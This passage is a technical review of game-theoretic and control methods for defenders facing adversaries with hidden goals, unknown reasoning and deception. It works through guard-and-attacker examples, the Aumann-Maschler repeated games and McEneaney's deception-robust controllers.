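The older method has the better bound when there are two players. It also finds robust Nash equilibria, although computing them may take a very long time, while Wang's algorithm finds only robust coarse correlated equilibria. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the older method's requirement by 4 and Wang's by 16. Other methods keep the requirement low by changing the uncertainty set. For example, Jiao and Li assume that the system jumps to the worst state with a fixed probability, which makes the worst case easy to average.

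Both methods in the table need a simulator that can produce outcomes for any state and combination of actions. Without one, the players learn only from what happens while they play, and the worst case may involve states they never visit. Zheng and Lin (2025) prove in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* that this can make learning impossible. In their two-player examples, any algorithm's regret, its total shortfall from equilibrium play, grows in proportion to the number of games played, so the average shortfall per game does not shrink toward zero.

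To rule this out, Zheng and Lin assume that the worst state in every game has a value of exactly zero, as if the players could always fall into a final state of total failure, like soldiers who risk their lives every day. Under this assumption, the players can describe the worst case by reweighting outcomes they have already seen, and with further assumptions about the structure of the game, regret grows only with the square root of the number of games. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend square-root regret to games too large to tabulate, where the players estimate values with general functions such as neural networks. Their bound depends on the complexity of those functions and does not explicitly include the number of states or joint actions. In their simulations, the robust algorithm coped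 much better with changed transition probabilities than a non-robust version.

Ghosh and colleagues also have to assume that the worst case leads only to states the players could reach in training, because otherwise regret can grow exponentially. The assumption is reasonable when the uncertainty is about friction or weather. Against an opponent it is weak because, like a relative-entropy penalty, it excludes moves missing from the defender's model.

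## Opponents whose goals and reasoning are unknown

A defender who can't infer the opponent's goal from a single attack has to assign probabilities to the possible goals and update them after each attack. Even a defender who knew the goal couldn't be sure where the next attack would come, because one opponent might work out where the guard will probably be, while another might attack whatever looks most valuable. Researchers have developed some tools for uncertainty about the opponent's goal and others for uncertainty about how well it reasons.

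### Types

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (Harsanyi, 1967) treats uncertain goals as the result of a lottery. Before play starts, chance draws a type for each player, which contains everything private about that player, such as its payoffs, available actions and knowledge. Each player sees its own type and holds a probability distribution over the others' types. A policy then has to give an action for every type the player might have been, and an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. For most of the paper, Harsanyi also assumes that the players' beliefs are consistent, meaning that each player's beliefs come from conditioning the same basic distribution, the common prior, on its own type.

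In the example of the guard and the two sites, suppose the attacker is either a saboteur, who gains whatever the defender loses (10 at A, 4 at B), or a thief, who gains 1 at A and 4 at B. The defender believes it is a thief with probability r and announces a probability p of guarding A. If p lies between 1/5 and 5/7, the saboteur strikes A and the thief strikes B, so the expected loss is

10(1 − p)(1 − r) + 4pr.

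In this game, a suspicion that the attacker is a thief is too weak to change the defender's decision if r is below 5/7. The defender still does best with p = 5/7 and loses 20/7, as if it knew nothing about the attacker's goals. If r is above 5/7, it should announce a probability just above 1/5, and with r = 0.9 the expected loss falls to about 1.5.

If the attacker will strike on two nights, the defender can use the first to learn the attacker's type. It sets p slightly below 5/7, so that the saboteur slightly prefers A and the thief prefers B. The site of the first strike then reveals the type, and the defender's expected loss barely rises. This works if the attacker treats each night separately. But a saboteur who thinks ahead will strike B on the first night, which loses it almost nothing because the two sites are nearly equal for it. The defender concludes that it faces a thief, moves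 the guard mostly to B, and loses 8 on average when the saboteur strikes A on the second night. The saboteur gains 10.9 from its two strikes instead of 5.7.

### Hiding a goal over many rounds

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began a theory of how much an informed player should use its knowledge when using it reveals it to the opponent. They developed the theory in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) recounts. In their model, chance picks one of several payoff tables, and only one player learns which. The two players then repeatedly play the zero-sum game defined by that table. Both see the actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs.

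Their standard example has two equally likely states. The informed player receives 1 at (row 1, column 1) in state 1 and at (row 2, column 2) in state 2, and 0 otherwise. This player could be an intruder who wants a document kept at either A or B. Each night the intruder enters one site while the guard stands at one, and it gains 1 only if it enters the right site and the guard is at the other. The defender sees which site the intruder enters but never learns whether it found anything.

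An intruder who uses its knowledge goes to the right site on the first night and finds it unguarded half the time, so it earns 1/2 on average. The defender then knows which document the intruder wants and guards that site every night, so the intruder earns nothing more. If the intruder instead enters a random site each night, the defender learns nothing. The intruder picks the right site half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times, so it earns 1/4 per night on average. If it chooses randomly until the last night and then uses its knowledge, it earns at least 2.75 over ten nights, compared with 1/2 if it uses its knowledge from the start.

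The intruder's best policy in a long game is thus to behave as if it didn't know its own goal. This defeats any program that assumes actions reveal the goal. Suppose that a plan-recognition program assumes intruders enter the site they want four times out of five. Each entry at A then multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, and three more entries at A than at B are enough for the program to give A a probability of 98%. An intruder who chooses a site by coin toss every night will soon produce a lead of three by chance, and the program will become very confident even though the entries contain no information about the goal.

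Complete hiding is not always best, and Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through two further examples. In one, the informed player can only lose. It loses 1 at (row 2, column 2) in state 1 and at (row 1, column 1) in state 2, so it should simply play the safe row and let the other side know. In the other, the informed player receives the amounts in this table:

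| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, row 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State 1, row 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State 2, row 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State 2, row 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent settles on column 2 in state 1 or column 1 in state 2 and loses nothing. If the informed player hides the state completely, the opponent can choose column 3, where its average loss is zero for either row. The informed player does best by partly revealing the state. It picks row 1 with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, then repeats the chosen row forever. An opponent who sees row 1 believes the state is 1 with probability 3/4. Its average losses from the three columns are then 3, 1 and 1, so it loses at least 1 per round.

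| Long-run average for the informed player | Reveals the state | Hides it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 (hide) |
| The player who can only lose | 0 | −1/4 | 0 (reveal) |
| The three-column game | 0 | 0 | 1 (reveal in part) |

One theorem covers all three. Let u(p) be the value of a single round when the uninformed player gives state 1 the probability p and the informed player doesn't use its knowledge. For the intruder, u(p) = p(1 − p). The long-run value of the repeated game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. The informed player can reach this value by biasing its first choice, which lets it split the other side's belief p into any set of new beliefs whose average is p. In the last example it splits 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4, and u is 1 at both. It can't do better, because a belief that must stay between 0 and 1 and always equals the average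 of its future values can't keep moving, so after a while the informed player is acting almost as if it knew nothing. By Renault's bound, the probability of either goal in the intruder's game shifts by at most 1/(2√T) per round on average over T rounds, or 0.05 over 100 rounds.

The uninformed player needs a matching policy, which it can build in two ways. One is to calculate its belief after each round and play the best mixture for that belief. This requires knowing the opponent's policy, because what an entry at A implies about the intruder's type depends on how often each type would go there. The other is Aumann and Maschler's original construction, which tracks what the losses would have been in each state. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) point out in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that this construction does not require knowing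 the opponent's policy, because it does not use beliefs.

In the intruder example, such a rule is simple. The defender tracks the share of nights on which the intruder entered A unguarded and the share on which it entered B unguarded. One of these is the true average loss, though the defender doesn't know which. The defender then guards A with a probability equal to A's share of the total excess over 1/4. If A's tally is 0.30 and B's is 0.26, the excesses are 0.05 and 0.01, so the defender guards A with probability 5/6. When neither tally is above 1/4, the defender can guard either site. In the long run both tallies settle at 1/4 or below, whatever the intruder wants or does. This is probably the most useful result in the theory for a defender facing a real enemy, because the defender needs neither a prior nor a model of the opponent's reasoning.

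Castellon Koltun and colleagues also show that part of this result can fail when the long-run average is replaced by another payoff that does not depend on any finite number of rounds, such as whether breakthroughs come more often than some threshold. For any such payoff, the informed player can still guarantee the amount given by the same concave function, and still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the uninformed player may have no single policy that holds the opponent to that amount, and some of these games have no value.

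### How well the opponent reasons

So far every opponent has calculated perfectly. Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (2012), show how strongly that assumption can affect an inference. In their example, an observed agent can carry out plan A, B or C, worth 9, 9 and 7 to it. The observations alone give the plans probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary plan recognition selects C, as does multiplying each probability by the plan's worth. Lisý and colleagues select B because, they argue, a rational agent would never choose a plan worth 7 when it could have one worth 9.

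This is right if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows exactly how much each plan is worth to it. A common way to relax the first condition is quantal response, a model in which people make mistakes but make the worse ones less often. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its worth). With λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In the example, C starts with a weight of exp(−2λ) relative to the others, so it remains the most likely plan as long as 0.5 exp(−2λ) exceeds 0.3, which holds up to λ ≈ 0.26. At that threshold the agent picks a plan worth 9 only 1.7 times as often as one worth 7, so the game-theoretic answer holds here even for a fairly careless agent.

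Against a careless attacker, the defender can do better than the equilibrium, though often not by much. Suppose the attacker in the original guard game chooses by quantal response with λ = 0.5. The best probability of guarding A is then about 0.78 instead of 5/7, and the expected loss is 2.76 instead of 2.86. If the attacker in fact reasons perfectly, it strikes B and the expected loss is 3.1, so the defender risks an extra loss of 0.25 to gain 0.1. The gain is large only if the attacker picks a site completely at random, in which case always guarding A reduces the expected loss to 2.

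Level-k models assume that players reason to a limited depth, rather than that they make random errors. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and each higher level responds to the one below. Suppose a level-0 attacker strikes the more valuable site, A. A level-1 defender guards A, a level-2 attacker strikes B, a level-3 defender guards B, and a level-4 attacker strikes A again. The choices keep cycling and never converge to the equilibrium mixture. Reasoning more steps ahead is not necessarily better, either. A defender who overestimates a simple attacker and guards B loses 10, while one who underestimates a more sophisticated attacker and guards A loses 4.

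These models have long been used in games. Chess programs traditionally assumed a perfect opponent, but *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) cites work from the 1980s and 1990s which recognised that a program could do better if it knew its opponent's limitations. Computing the best policy against a limited opponent is often harder than computing an exact zero-sum equilibrium. Kroer and Sandholm proved that finding the best policy against an opponent who looks only a few moves ahead is NP-hard in almost all games with hidden information. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) uses this result to explain why researchers turn to learning from data.

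### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis lets a defender account for uncertainty about both an opponent's goals and its reasoning in one calculation. *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, by Banks, Rios and Ríos Insua, covers the case of an analyst who advises only one side. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible goals, resources and levels of optimism, and to the ways it might reason, such as playing minimax or thinking k levels deep. For each combination, the analyst solves the opponent's problem from the opponent's point of view. This gives a probability distribution over the opponent's actions, and the analyst picks the action with the best expected result against it. The book applies this method to Somali pirates, fare evaders and pickpockets, among others. A reviewer for the library magazine *CHOICE* called the models "generally intractable" but praised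 the case studies.

In the guard example, suppose the defender knows only that B is worth 4 to the attacker and that A is worth between 1 and 10, with all values equally likely. The attacker can't see the guard. With probability 1 − w, it assumes the guard chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, so it attacks A whenever A is worth more than 4, which has probability 2/3. With probability w, it uses game theory and expects the guard to be at A with probability 5/7. It would then attack A only if A were worth more than 10, so it always attacks B. The probability of an attack on B is therefore w + (1 − w)/3.

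If w = 0.5, this is 0.67 and the defender should always guard A. If w = 0.6, it is 0.73, which is above 5/7, and the defender should always guard B. The expected loss is 2.67 in both cases, slightly below the 2.86 of the equilibrium mixture. But nobody can measure w, and a change of 0.1 switches the defender from always guarding A to always guarding B. If the attacker finds out that the guard is always at B, the defender loses 10.

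Supporters of a common prior object on principle to letting the analyst assign beliefs freely. On Harsanyi's view, people with the same information would hold the same beliefs, so when two sides disagree, the modeller should look for information that one has and the other lacks. If the analyst can assign any beliefs to anyone, almost any attack is a sensible reply to some belief, and the prediction reflects the analyst's choices more than the opponent. A common prior also lets each side predict the other, which a private guess does not.

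The case for adversarial risk analysis is that enemies do not share a prior and can't compare their estimates. An attacker may know nothing of the defender's estimate, and the defender still has to act. Even two players with a common prior may be unable to predict each other if their game has uncountably many equilibria, as in Başar's result. Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, favor adversarial risk analysis for these reasons. They exclude game-theoretic algorithms from their tests because such algorithms look for an equilibrium between rational players, whereas their aim is to adapt to opponents of any kind.

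A common prior is a weak safeguard because it gives no protection if it is wrong. In the intruder's game, suppose both sides start with a probability of 0.9 that the document is at A. The value of the game is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per night, well below 1/4. The defender's optimal policy achieves this by allowing a loss of 0.01 if the document is at A and 0.81 if it is at B. An analyst who arrives at 0.9 by subjective judgement faces the same risk. The rule with the two tallies guarantees 1/4 at either site without using any prior, so in a zero-sum game the defender can avoid the dispute over priors by accepting that known loss. The defender can't do this in a general-sum game, where it hopes to make use of the attacker's own interests.

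### Where the regress stops

Each side's action depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. Level-k models and adversarial risk analysis stop this reasoning after a few steps and use a guess for the last one. At an equilibrium, further reasoning gives neither side a reason to change its action. This resolves the problem only if both sides have reached the same equilibrium, which may be unrealistic for an unfamiliar opponent. Harsanyi's types represent the whole chain of expectations by including beliefs about the other's beliefs, but every player must then know the distribution that generates the types.

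Aumann and Maschler's theorem assumes that the informed player knows the other side's initial beliefs. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, keep that player fully informed about the payoffs but make it unsure of its opponent's beliefs. The game then need not have a value. The most that one side can guarantee itself may be less than the lowest amount to which the other can limit it, so the two sides have no single number to plan around. An intruder who knows what it wants, but not whether the defender suspects it, is in this position, which seems common.

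Following the chain further also takes a lot of computation. Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes model an opponent's hidden beliefs, including its beliefs about us. Nashed and Zilberstein report that solving them probably requires doubly exponential effort even under simplifying assumptions, so most researchers use approximations. In practice, analysts tend to stop at the depth their computers can handle. In the guard's game, stopping at any fixed level gives a definite posting, which an opponent who reasons one level further can defeat, so a defender who stops early should at least keep randomising.

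### Learning the opponent's policy by counting

The defender can learn the opponent's behaviour by observing it instead of deriving it from the opponent's goals. Threatened Markov decision processes, which grew out of adversarial risk analysis, need the least theory to do this. Ružejnikov and Guy's program counts how often the opponent has taken each action in each state, starting every count at 1, and treats the resulting frequencies as the opponent's policy. It then plans with a Bellman equation in which both sides' actions affect the next state, and it never models the opponent's goals.

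The method assumes that the program sees the opponent's action after each step, that the opponent's choice depends only on the current state, and that its habits change slowly if at all. Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that attackers often conceal their actions. The planning equation is also optimistic about later steps. The two sides move simultaneously, but the equation takes the best reply to each possible opponent action and then averages over those actions, as if the program would see the opponent move first. In the guard's game, this would put tomorrow's estimated loss at zero, because a guard who sees the attack coming always stands at the right site, while the actual loss against the equilibrium attacker is 20/7.

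The test was a game on a 7 by 7 grid in which two players race for two coins. A player who takes both coins wins, and the game is a draw if each takes one. Moves go in a wrong direction 30% of the time. The figures are percentages of the last 100 games of each run, averaged over 1,000 runs of 40,000 games each.

| The program | Its opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the game's dynamics and the opponent's policy | Heads for the nearest coin | 18.5 | 11.5 | 70.0 |
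| Knows the dynamics, learns the policy | Heads for the nearest coin | 16.8 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| Learns both | Heads for the nearest coin | 5.0 | 16.1 | 78.9 |
| Knows the dynamics, learns the policy | Learner that ignores opponents | 40.6 | 1.4 | 58.0 |
| Learns both | Learner that ignores opponents | 26.9 | 4.1 | 69.0 |
| Learns both, players can push each other | Learner that ignores opponents | 29.4 | 22.4 | 48.1 |

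Learning the opponent's policy adds very little difficulty once the program knows how the world works, as the first two rows show. Learning both at once is much harder. After 40,000 games, the program still loses three times as often as it wins against a player with a fixed, simple rule, although that player knows where the coins are and the program doesn't. The program does beat learners that were adapting to it, which is mildly encouraging, but none of them was trying to mislead it.

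An opponent who knows the defender's method can do a lot of damage. Suppose the guard goes to B each night if the estimated probability of an attack there, based on past counts, is above 5/7, and to A otherwise. The attacker has seen the same attacks, so it can make the same calculation and strike the other site. The estimate hovers around 5/7, the attacks fall on B five nights in seven, and the average loss is 40/7, or 5.7. The defender would lose the same amount to an attacker who watches the guard take up its post. The counts are accurate throughout, but a fixed rule for responding to them makes the guard predictable. How to limit the damage is a large subject of its own.

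### Keeping every opponent that fits the data

*A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that keeps a whole set of possible opponents and discards only those the data rule out, whereas counting produces one best estimate. The system is linear, as in H-infinity control, and has two players with quadratic costs. The controller is given how the system moves and how its own actions affect it, but not the opponent's costs, policy or effect on the system. The method assumes that the opponent acts in proportion to the state, apart from deviations that, together with outside disturbances, stay within a known bound.

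For example, let the state be a single number x, let the opponent push with strength θx for some unknown θ, and let the deviations be at most 0.1. An observed push of y at state x means θ lies within 0.1/x of y/x. Every observation gives such an interval, and the true θ lies in all of them. With more dimensions, the intervals become flat-sided regions, and their intersection is a polytope. The controller looks for an action rule that keeps the system stable at every corner of the polytope, which is enough to keep it stable for every opponent inside. It repeats the search as new data shrink the polytope.

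The stability guarantee therefore holds from the first step, provided the initial set contains the true opponent. Bianchin and colleagues also prove that the controller's policy converges to an approximate Nash strategy if the data keep varying enough. They simulated a robot arm that a person and a controller move together. With plenty of data, the controller's two gains were 14.10 and 12.52, close to the equilibrium values of 13.81 and 12.05. After only six samples, the robust controller was stable against all four extreme opponents that still fitted the data, while a controller designed for the average estimate was unstable against one of them.

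The person and the robot in this simulation want the arm to reach the same target, so it does not test the method against a hostile opponent. The method also never restores a possible opponent it has discarded, so its guarantee no longer holds if a hostile opponent changes its policy after the learning phase and moves outside the set. Bianchin and colleagues let the opponent adapt in any way that stays within the bound, whereas earlier methods made the stronger assumption that both sides learn by the same rule. But someone still has to choose a bound tight enough to be informative without excluding the opponent's actual behavior.

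The convergence result also depends on a condition that good control undermines. In the one-number example, an observation at x = 0.2 determines θ to within ±0.5, while one at x = 2 determines it to within ±0.05. A good controller keeps x near zero and so stops learning. If its loss is x², observing at x = 2 instead of x = 0.2 makes the estimate ten times as precise but raises the loss from 0.04 to 4. Control engineers have known about this conflict between controlling and learning since Alexander Feldbaum's work on dual control in 1960.

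### Acting in order to learn

A decision maker can deliberately give up some performance to learn about an opponent's intent. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who moves along a path and a follower who tracks it. The follower tries to stay at M times the leader's position, where M represents its hidden intent. The leader chooses its movements to stay near its own planned route while making the follower's response as informative as possible about M.

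Hu and colleagues measure this by the Fisher information, which says how sharply the observations distinguish nearby values of M. The variance of the leader's estimate can't be lower than one divided by it. The information grows with the size of the leader's movements, because a follower who multiplies something close to zero by M ends up close to zero for any M. So the leader has to swing away from its route. They varied how heavily the leader weighs its route against information:

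| Weight on the route relative to information | Fisher information | Smallest possible standard error for M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.146 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 8 |
| 25 | 0.004 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 32 |

The true M in these simulations was 1, so even the most inquisitive leader learns little about it from one episode. Information adds up over repeated episodes, but bringing the standard error down to 0.5 would take about 27 episodes at the first setting and about 4,000 at the last, so a leader that sticks to its task will in effect never learn M.

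The assumptions favour the leader. It knows the follower's costs and dynamics, except for M and the follower's preference for randomising, and it observes the follower's whole path. The follower sees the leader's whole path before starting but doesn't know that the leader is trying to learn anything. The follower randomises its actions to conceal its intent, but this fails in the model because the random parts average out in continuous time and leave its path unchanged. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomising may matter with discrete observations and more dimensions, and they leave a follower who deliberately distorts its path to future work.

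Aumann and Maschler analysed that last case, in which a player knows that the other side is drawing conclusions from its behaviour. A follower who realised that the leader's swings were a test could respond as a different M would, accepting some tracking error, just as the saboteur strikes B on the first night. Whether it would do so depends on how much it loses by pretending and how long the leader will rely on the answer. The leader can choose a test that makes this loss larger. In the guard's game, if the defender lowers p from 5/7 to 0.6 on the first night, a strike on B brings the saboteur only 2.4 and a strike on A brings 4. The saboteur now loses 1.6 by pretending, but it still stands to gain more than 5 on the second night, so it pretends anyway. The defender would have to lower p below about 0.35 before the first-night loss outweighed that gain, and an honest saboteur would then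 take at least 6.5 from the defender on average in a single night.

The defender also has reason to hide what it has learned. Nashed and Zilberstein note that exploiting an opponent's weakness at once shows the opponent that the weakness is known, and may forfeit a better chance later. Most of the papers in their survey either assume an immediate best response or don't discuss the timing. Nashed and Zilberstein also found few experiments that measure how well the responses work rather than how accurate the predictions are.

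## Hidden information and deception

The defenders in the previous section could usually see what the opponent did, though they often didn't know its goals. But many opponents also hide their forces and set out decoys, so the defender has to act on observations that the opponent has partly chosen.

### Estimating first and acting afterwards

Engineers usually handle imperfect sensors in two stages. They estimate the state from the readings, then act as if the estimate were exact. For linear systems with quadratic losses and random noise, this loses nothing, a result called the separation principle. Take a vehicle whose position develops as

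x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where w is wind that averages zero. A sensor reads the position with a random error n(t). The engineer keeps an estimate z and moves it halfway towards each reading, which is the best choice if the sensor noise has twice the variance of the wind:

z(t+1) = z(t) + u(t) + ½ × (reading − z(t)).

The error e = x − z then develops as

e(t+1) = ½e(t) + w(t) − ½n(t).

The action u cancels, so the engineer's choice of u doesn't affect the error in the estimate. The expected value of x² is z² plus the variance of that error, so the engineer can concentrate on z.

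If an opponent pushes the vehicle by v(t), which the engineer can't see, the error gains the term v(t). An opponent who pushes by 1 at every step keeps the estimate 2 units behind the vehicle on average. The engineer could add 1 to the estimate at every step, but then an opponent who stops pushing leaves the estimate 2 units ahead. The right estimator depends on the opponent's policy, and the opponent's best policy depends on the estimator. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, call the estimation problem ill-posed until the policies are specified. Each side also has a reason to choose actions for their effect on the other's estimate, which game theorists call signalling.

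The H-infinity solution for imperfect sensors avoids part of this difficulty because, as Guan and colleagues point out, it assumes that both players receive the same readings. Players with separate sensors face the endless chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs described in the previous section. Guan and colleagues end this chain by having each player assume that the other's estimate equals its own on average. Their program holds the policies fixed and runs the estimators forwards in time, then holds the estimators fixed and computes the policies backwards, and repeats. It searches only for linear policies, which are not optimal in general for such games.

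The case for this shortcut is numerical evidence that a few levels of belief come close to the full chain in linear-quadratic games. The assumption is still awkward for a deceiver, who knows that the estimate it has planted is false.

### When a sensor is worth trusting

*Application and Value of Deception* describes an air-strike game that lets one calculate how much a sensor is worth when the other side can fool it. The attacker, who relies on sensors, strikes one of two targets, and the defender divides three units between them. The attacker's loss is 0 if the target has no units, c₁ if it has one, c₂ if it has two and 1 if it has three. The defender can camouflage its units or leave one in plain view.

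Suppose c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.8. The attacker's sensors detect two camouflaged units with probability 0.5, a single camouflaged unit with probability 0.3 and a single displayed unit with probability 0.8. The defender's best policy is to put two units at a random target and one at the other, and to display the lone unit 40% of the time. The attacker then detects something at the weaker target with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as at the stronger one. Its readings contain no information about which target is weaker, so it can do no better than choose a target at random. Its average loss is then 0.65, the same as with no sensors. If the defender always displayed the lone unit, the attacker could reduce its loss by striking wherever it detected something.

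The sensors regain some value if they detect two hidden units more often than one displayed unit. If the chance of detecting the displayed unit falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the attacker should strike where it detects nothing, and its average loss falls slightly, to 0.635.

Sensors that the defender can fool may also be useful to the attacker if fooling them weakens the defence. Let c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.4, so that divided defences protect poorly, and let the sensors detect three camouflaged units with probability 0.7. Without sensors, the attacker would face all three units half the time and lose 0.5 on average. With the original sensors, which detect a displayed unit with probability 0.8, it loses 0.32. The attacker follows the sensors about half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The defender can still mislead it, but only by dividing its units.

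An opponent can also deceive a player who sees everything but can't calculate far enough ahead. Hespanha's chapter describes how people once beat chess programs by offering moves that looked good within the programs' horizon but turned out badly later. The decoys that drained the interceptor's battery worked the same way.

### What the defender has to remember

An information state is a summary of past observations that suffices for choosing the next action. If the observations contain only ordinary noise, the probability distribution over the possible states is an information state. Bayes' rule updates this distribution after each observation. For n states, the distribution consists of n − 1 independent numbers.

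A defender facing a deceptive opponent has to estimate what it would have cost the opponent to produce the observations. In a game without chance events, the defender needs one such cost for each possible state. McEneaney (2011), in *Idempotent Method for Deception Games*, updates these costs by a rule much like Bayes' rule, except that it adds costs where Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities. For each action, the defender then subtracts each state's cost from the loss in that state, and chooses the action whose largest result is smallest.

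In the guard's game, suppose a scout reports where the attacker is gathering, and that faking a report costs the attacker 3, in the same units as the defender's losses. If the scout reports B, the attacker is either at B, at no cost, or at A, at a cost of 3. Guarding A has a worst case of 4 and guarding B has a worst case of 10 − 3 = 7, so the defender should guard A despite the report. After two reports of B the worst cases are equal. After three, the worst case of guarding B falls to 10 − 9 = 1, so the defender should guard B. A defender who simply assumed the scout was wrong one time in five, and who initially thought A and B equally likely, would guard B after a single report. However, if one decoy can fool the scout three times, the second and third reports add no information, so the defender has to know what each act of deception costs the attacker.

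The defender needs a much larger summary when chance and deception are both present. Suppose the scout is right 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time when the attacker uses deception. The defender started with even odds, and the scout reports B.

| If the attacker is at A, it | If the attacker is at B, it | Probability of B by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | does nothing | 0.8 |
| deceives | does nothing | 0.5 |
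| does nothing | deceives | 0.5 |
| deceives | deceives | 0.2 |

The defender doesn't know which row applies, so it has to consider every distribution that the attacker could have made correct, along with the cost of doing so. McEneaney's *A Class of Tractable Partially Observed Discrete Stochastic Games* therefore defines the information state as a function that assigns a cost to each possible distribution. With two states, a distribution is a single number from 0 to 1, and the information state is a curve over that interval. With twelve states, a distribution is eleven numbers, and a table of costs for every distribution with probabilities in steps of one tenth has 352,716 entries. That table is still an approximation, because the exact function covers infinitely many distributions.

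McEneaney found games in which this function stays manageable. In these games, the losses depend only on how the game ends, and the defender starts with a known distribution that the opponent couldn't influence. The losses therefore include no separate penalty for deception, though deception may harm the opponent indirectly, for instance if it loses aircraft in a feint. Only finitely many beliefs are possible at any time, and the information state is a list of them. In the scout's case, the list is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after one report of B. After two reports of B it also contains 0.06 and 0.94.

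### Three ways to act on doubtful reports

In *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making*, McEneaney and Singh (2007) compared three controllers for a side that sees only part of the state. All three use either V(i), the expected loss from state i onwards if both sides could see the state, or an extension of V.

The naive controller finds the most likely state and takes the action that would be best if that state were certain. The cautious controller does the same with the state that maximises

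ln q(i) + κV(i),

where q(i) is the probability of state i, calculated with an assumed model of how the opponent acts. The formula comes from risk-sensitive control, and κ sets how strongly the controller leans towards dangerous states. For example, if the two possible states have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and future losses of 2 and 5, the controller acts on the unlikely one once κ exceeds ln 4 / 3, or about 0.46. With κ = 0 it is the naive controller. As κ grows without limit, it always assumes the worst possible state and ignores its observations.

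The deception-robust controller solves the partially observed game. It picks the action u that minimises

max over q of [ I(q) + L(q, u) ],

where I is the function over beliefs described above, negative where a belief would cost the opponent something, and L(q, u) is the expected future loss if q is the correct distribution and the opponent replies with full knowledge of the state.

Unlike the robust controller, the two estimate-based controllers always act as if one particular state were certain, which can rule out the best action. Suppose two aircraft guard two roads. Sending both to the right road loses 2, sending both to the wrong one loses 20, and sending one to each loses 6. At even odds, splitting them is best, since sending both to one road loses 11 on average. But splitting them is not best in either state, so neither estimate-based controller would ever do it.

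### The test with decoys and stealth

In McEneaney and Singh's test, the opponent has four ground units, such as tanks, and two routes to a valuable asset. It can use decoys to exaggerate its strength on one route and stealth to hide units on the other. The defender has two unmanned aircraft that can destroy the ground units and can't be shot down, but they need at least two time steps to change routes. The defender loses 1 point for each ground unit that survives, and 20 if a real unit reaches the asset before time runs out.

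McEneaney and Singh varied κ from 0 to 10 and ran 8,000 simulated games for each point. The cautious controller did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6, where it clearly beat the naive one. Its losses then rose with κ, and for large κ it did worse than the naive controller. The deception-robust controller had lower losses than both at every κ tested. Since the loss must lie between 0 and 24, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.13, so sampling error can explain small bumps in the curve but not large differences between controllers.

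The test favoured the cautious controller in one respect, because McEneaney and Singh could find its best κ by trying many values in the same game they used for the comparison. A real defender would have to choose κ beforehand. The right value also depends on the scale of the losses: if every loss were doubled, the same behaviour would require half the κ. With numbers like those in the test, it is easy to see why a high κ gave poor results. If a harmless state has a future loss of 1 and a disastrous one a loss of 20, a κ of just 0.37 is enough to make the controller treat a disaster as certain when the odds against it are a thousand to one.

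This evidence comes from a single small game, so we can't infer from it how large the advantage would be elsewhere. It does support the argument that a defender should use its observations without taking them at face value, as most versions of the air-strike game also suggest.

### The saddle-point assumption

McEneaney and Singh prove that if the defender departs from the robust controller's action, the opponent can make it do worse than the controller's guarantee. The proof needs that action to be strictly better than the alternatives. It also assumes that at every time

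max over q of min over u of [ I(q) + L(q, u) ] = min over u of max over q of [ I(q) + L(q, u) ].

In words, the defender must do no worse by choosing its action before it learns which belief is correct. *Some Classes of Imperfect Information Finite State-Space Stochastic Games with Finite-Dimensional Solutions* also relies on a saddle-point assumption to prove that the function over beliefs is an information state.

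The assumption fails in the scout's example. After one report of B, the probability of B is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on what the attacker did. The defender's expected losses are as follows.

| Defender's choice | Belief 0.2 | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.8 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Guard B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Guard A with probability 5/7, otherwise B | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

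A defender who knew the correct belief and chose the better site would have an expected loss of at most 2. A defender who doesn't know it can guarantee only an expected loss of at most 3.2 with a fixed choice. This gap matters when the program plans further ahead, because it calculates future losses as if the defender will know the correct distribution at every later step. One step earlier, it would therefore calculate a maximum expected loss of 2 here.

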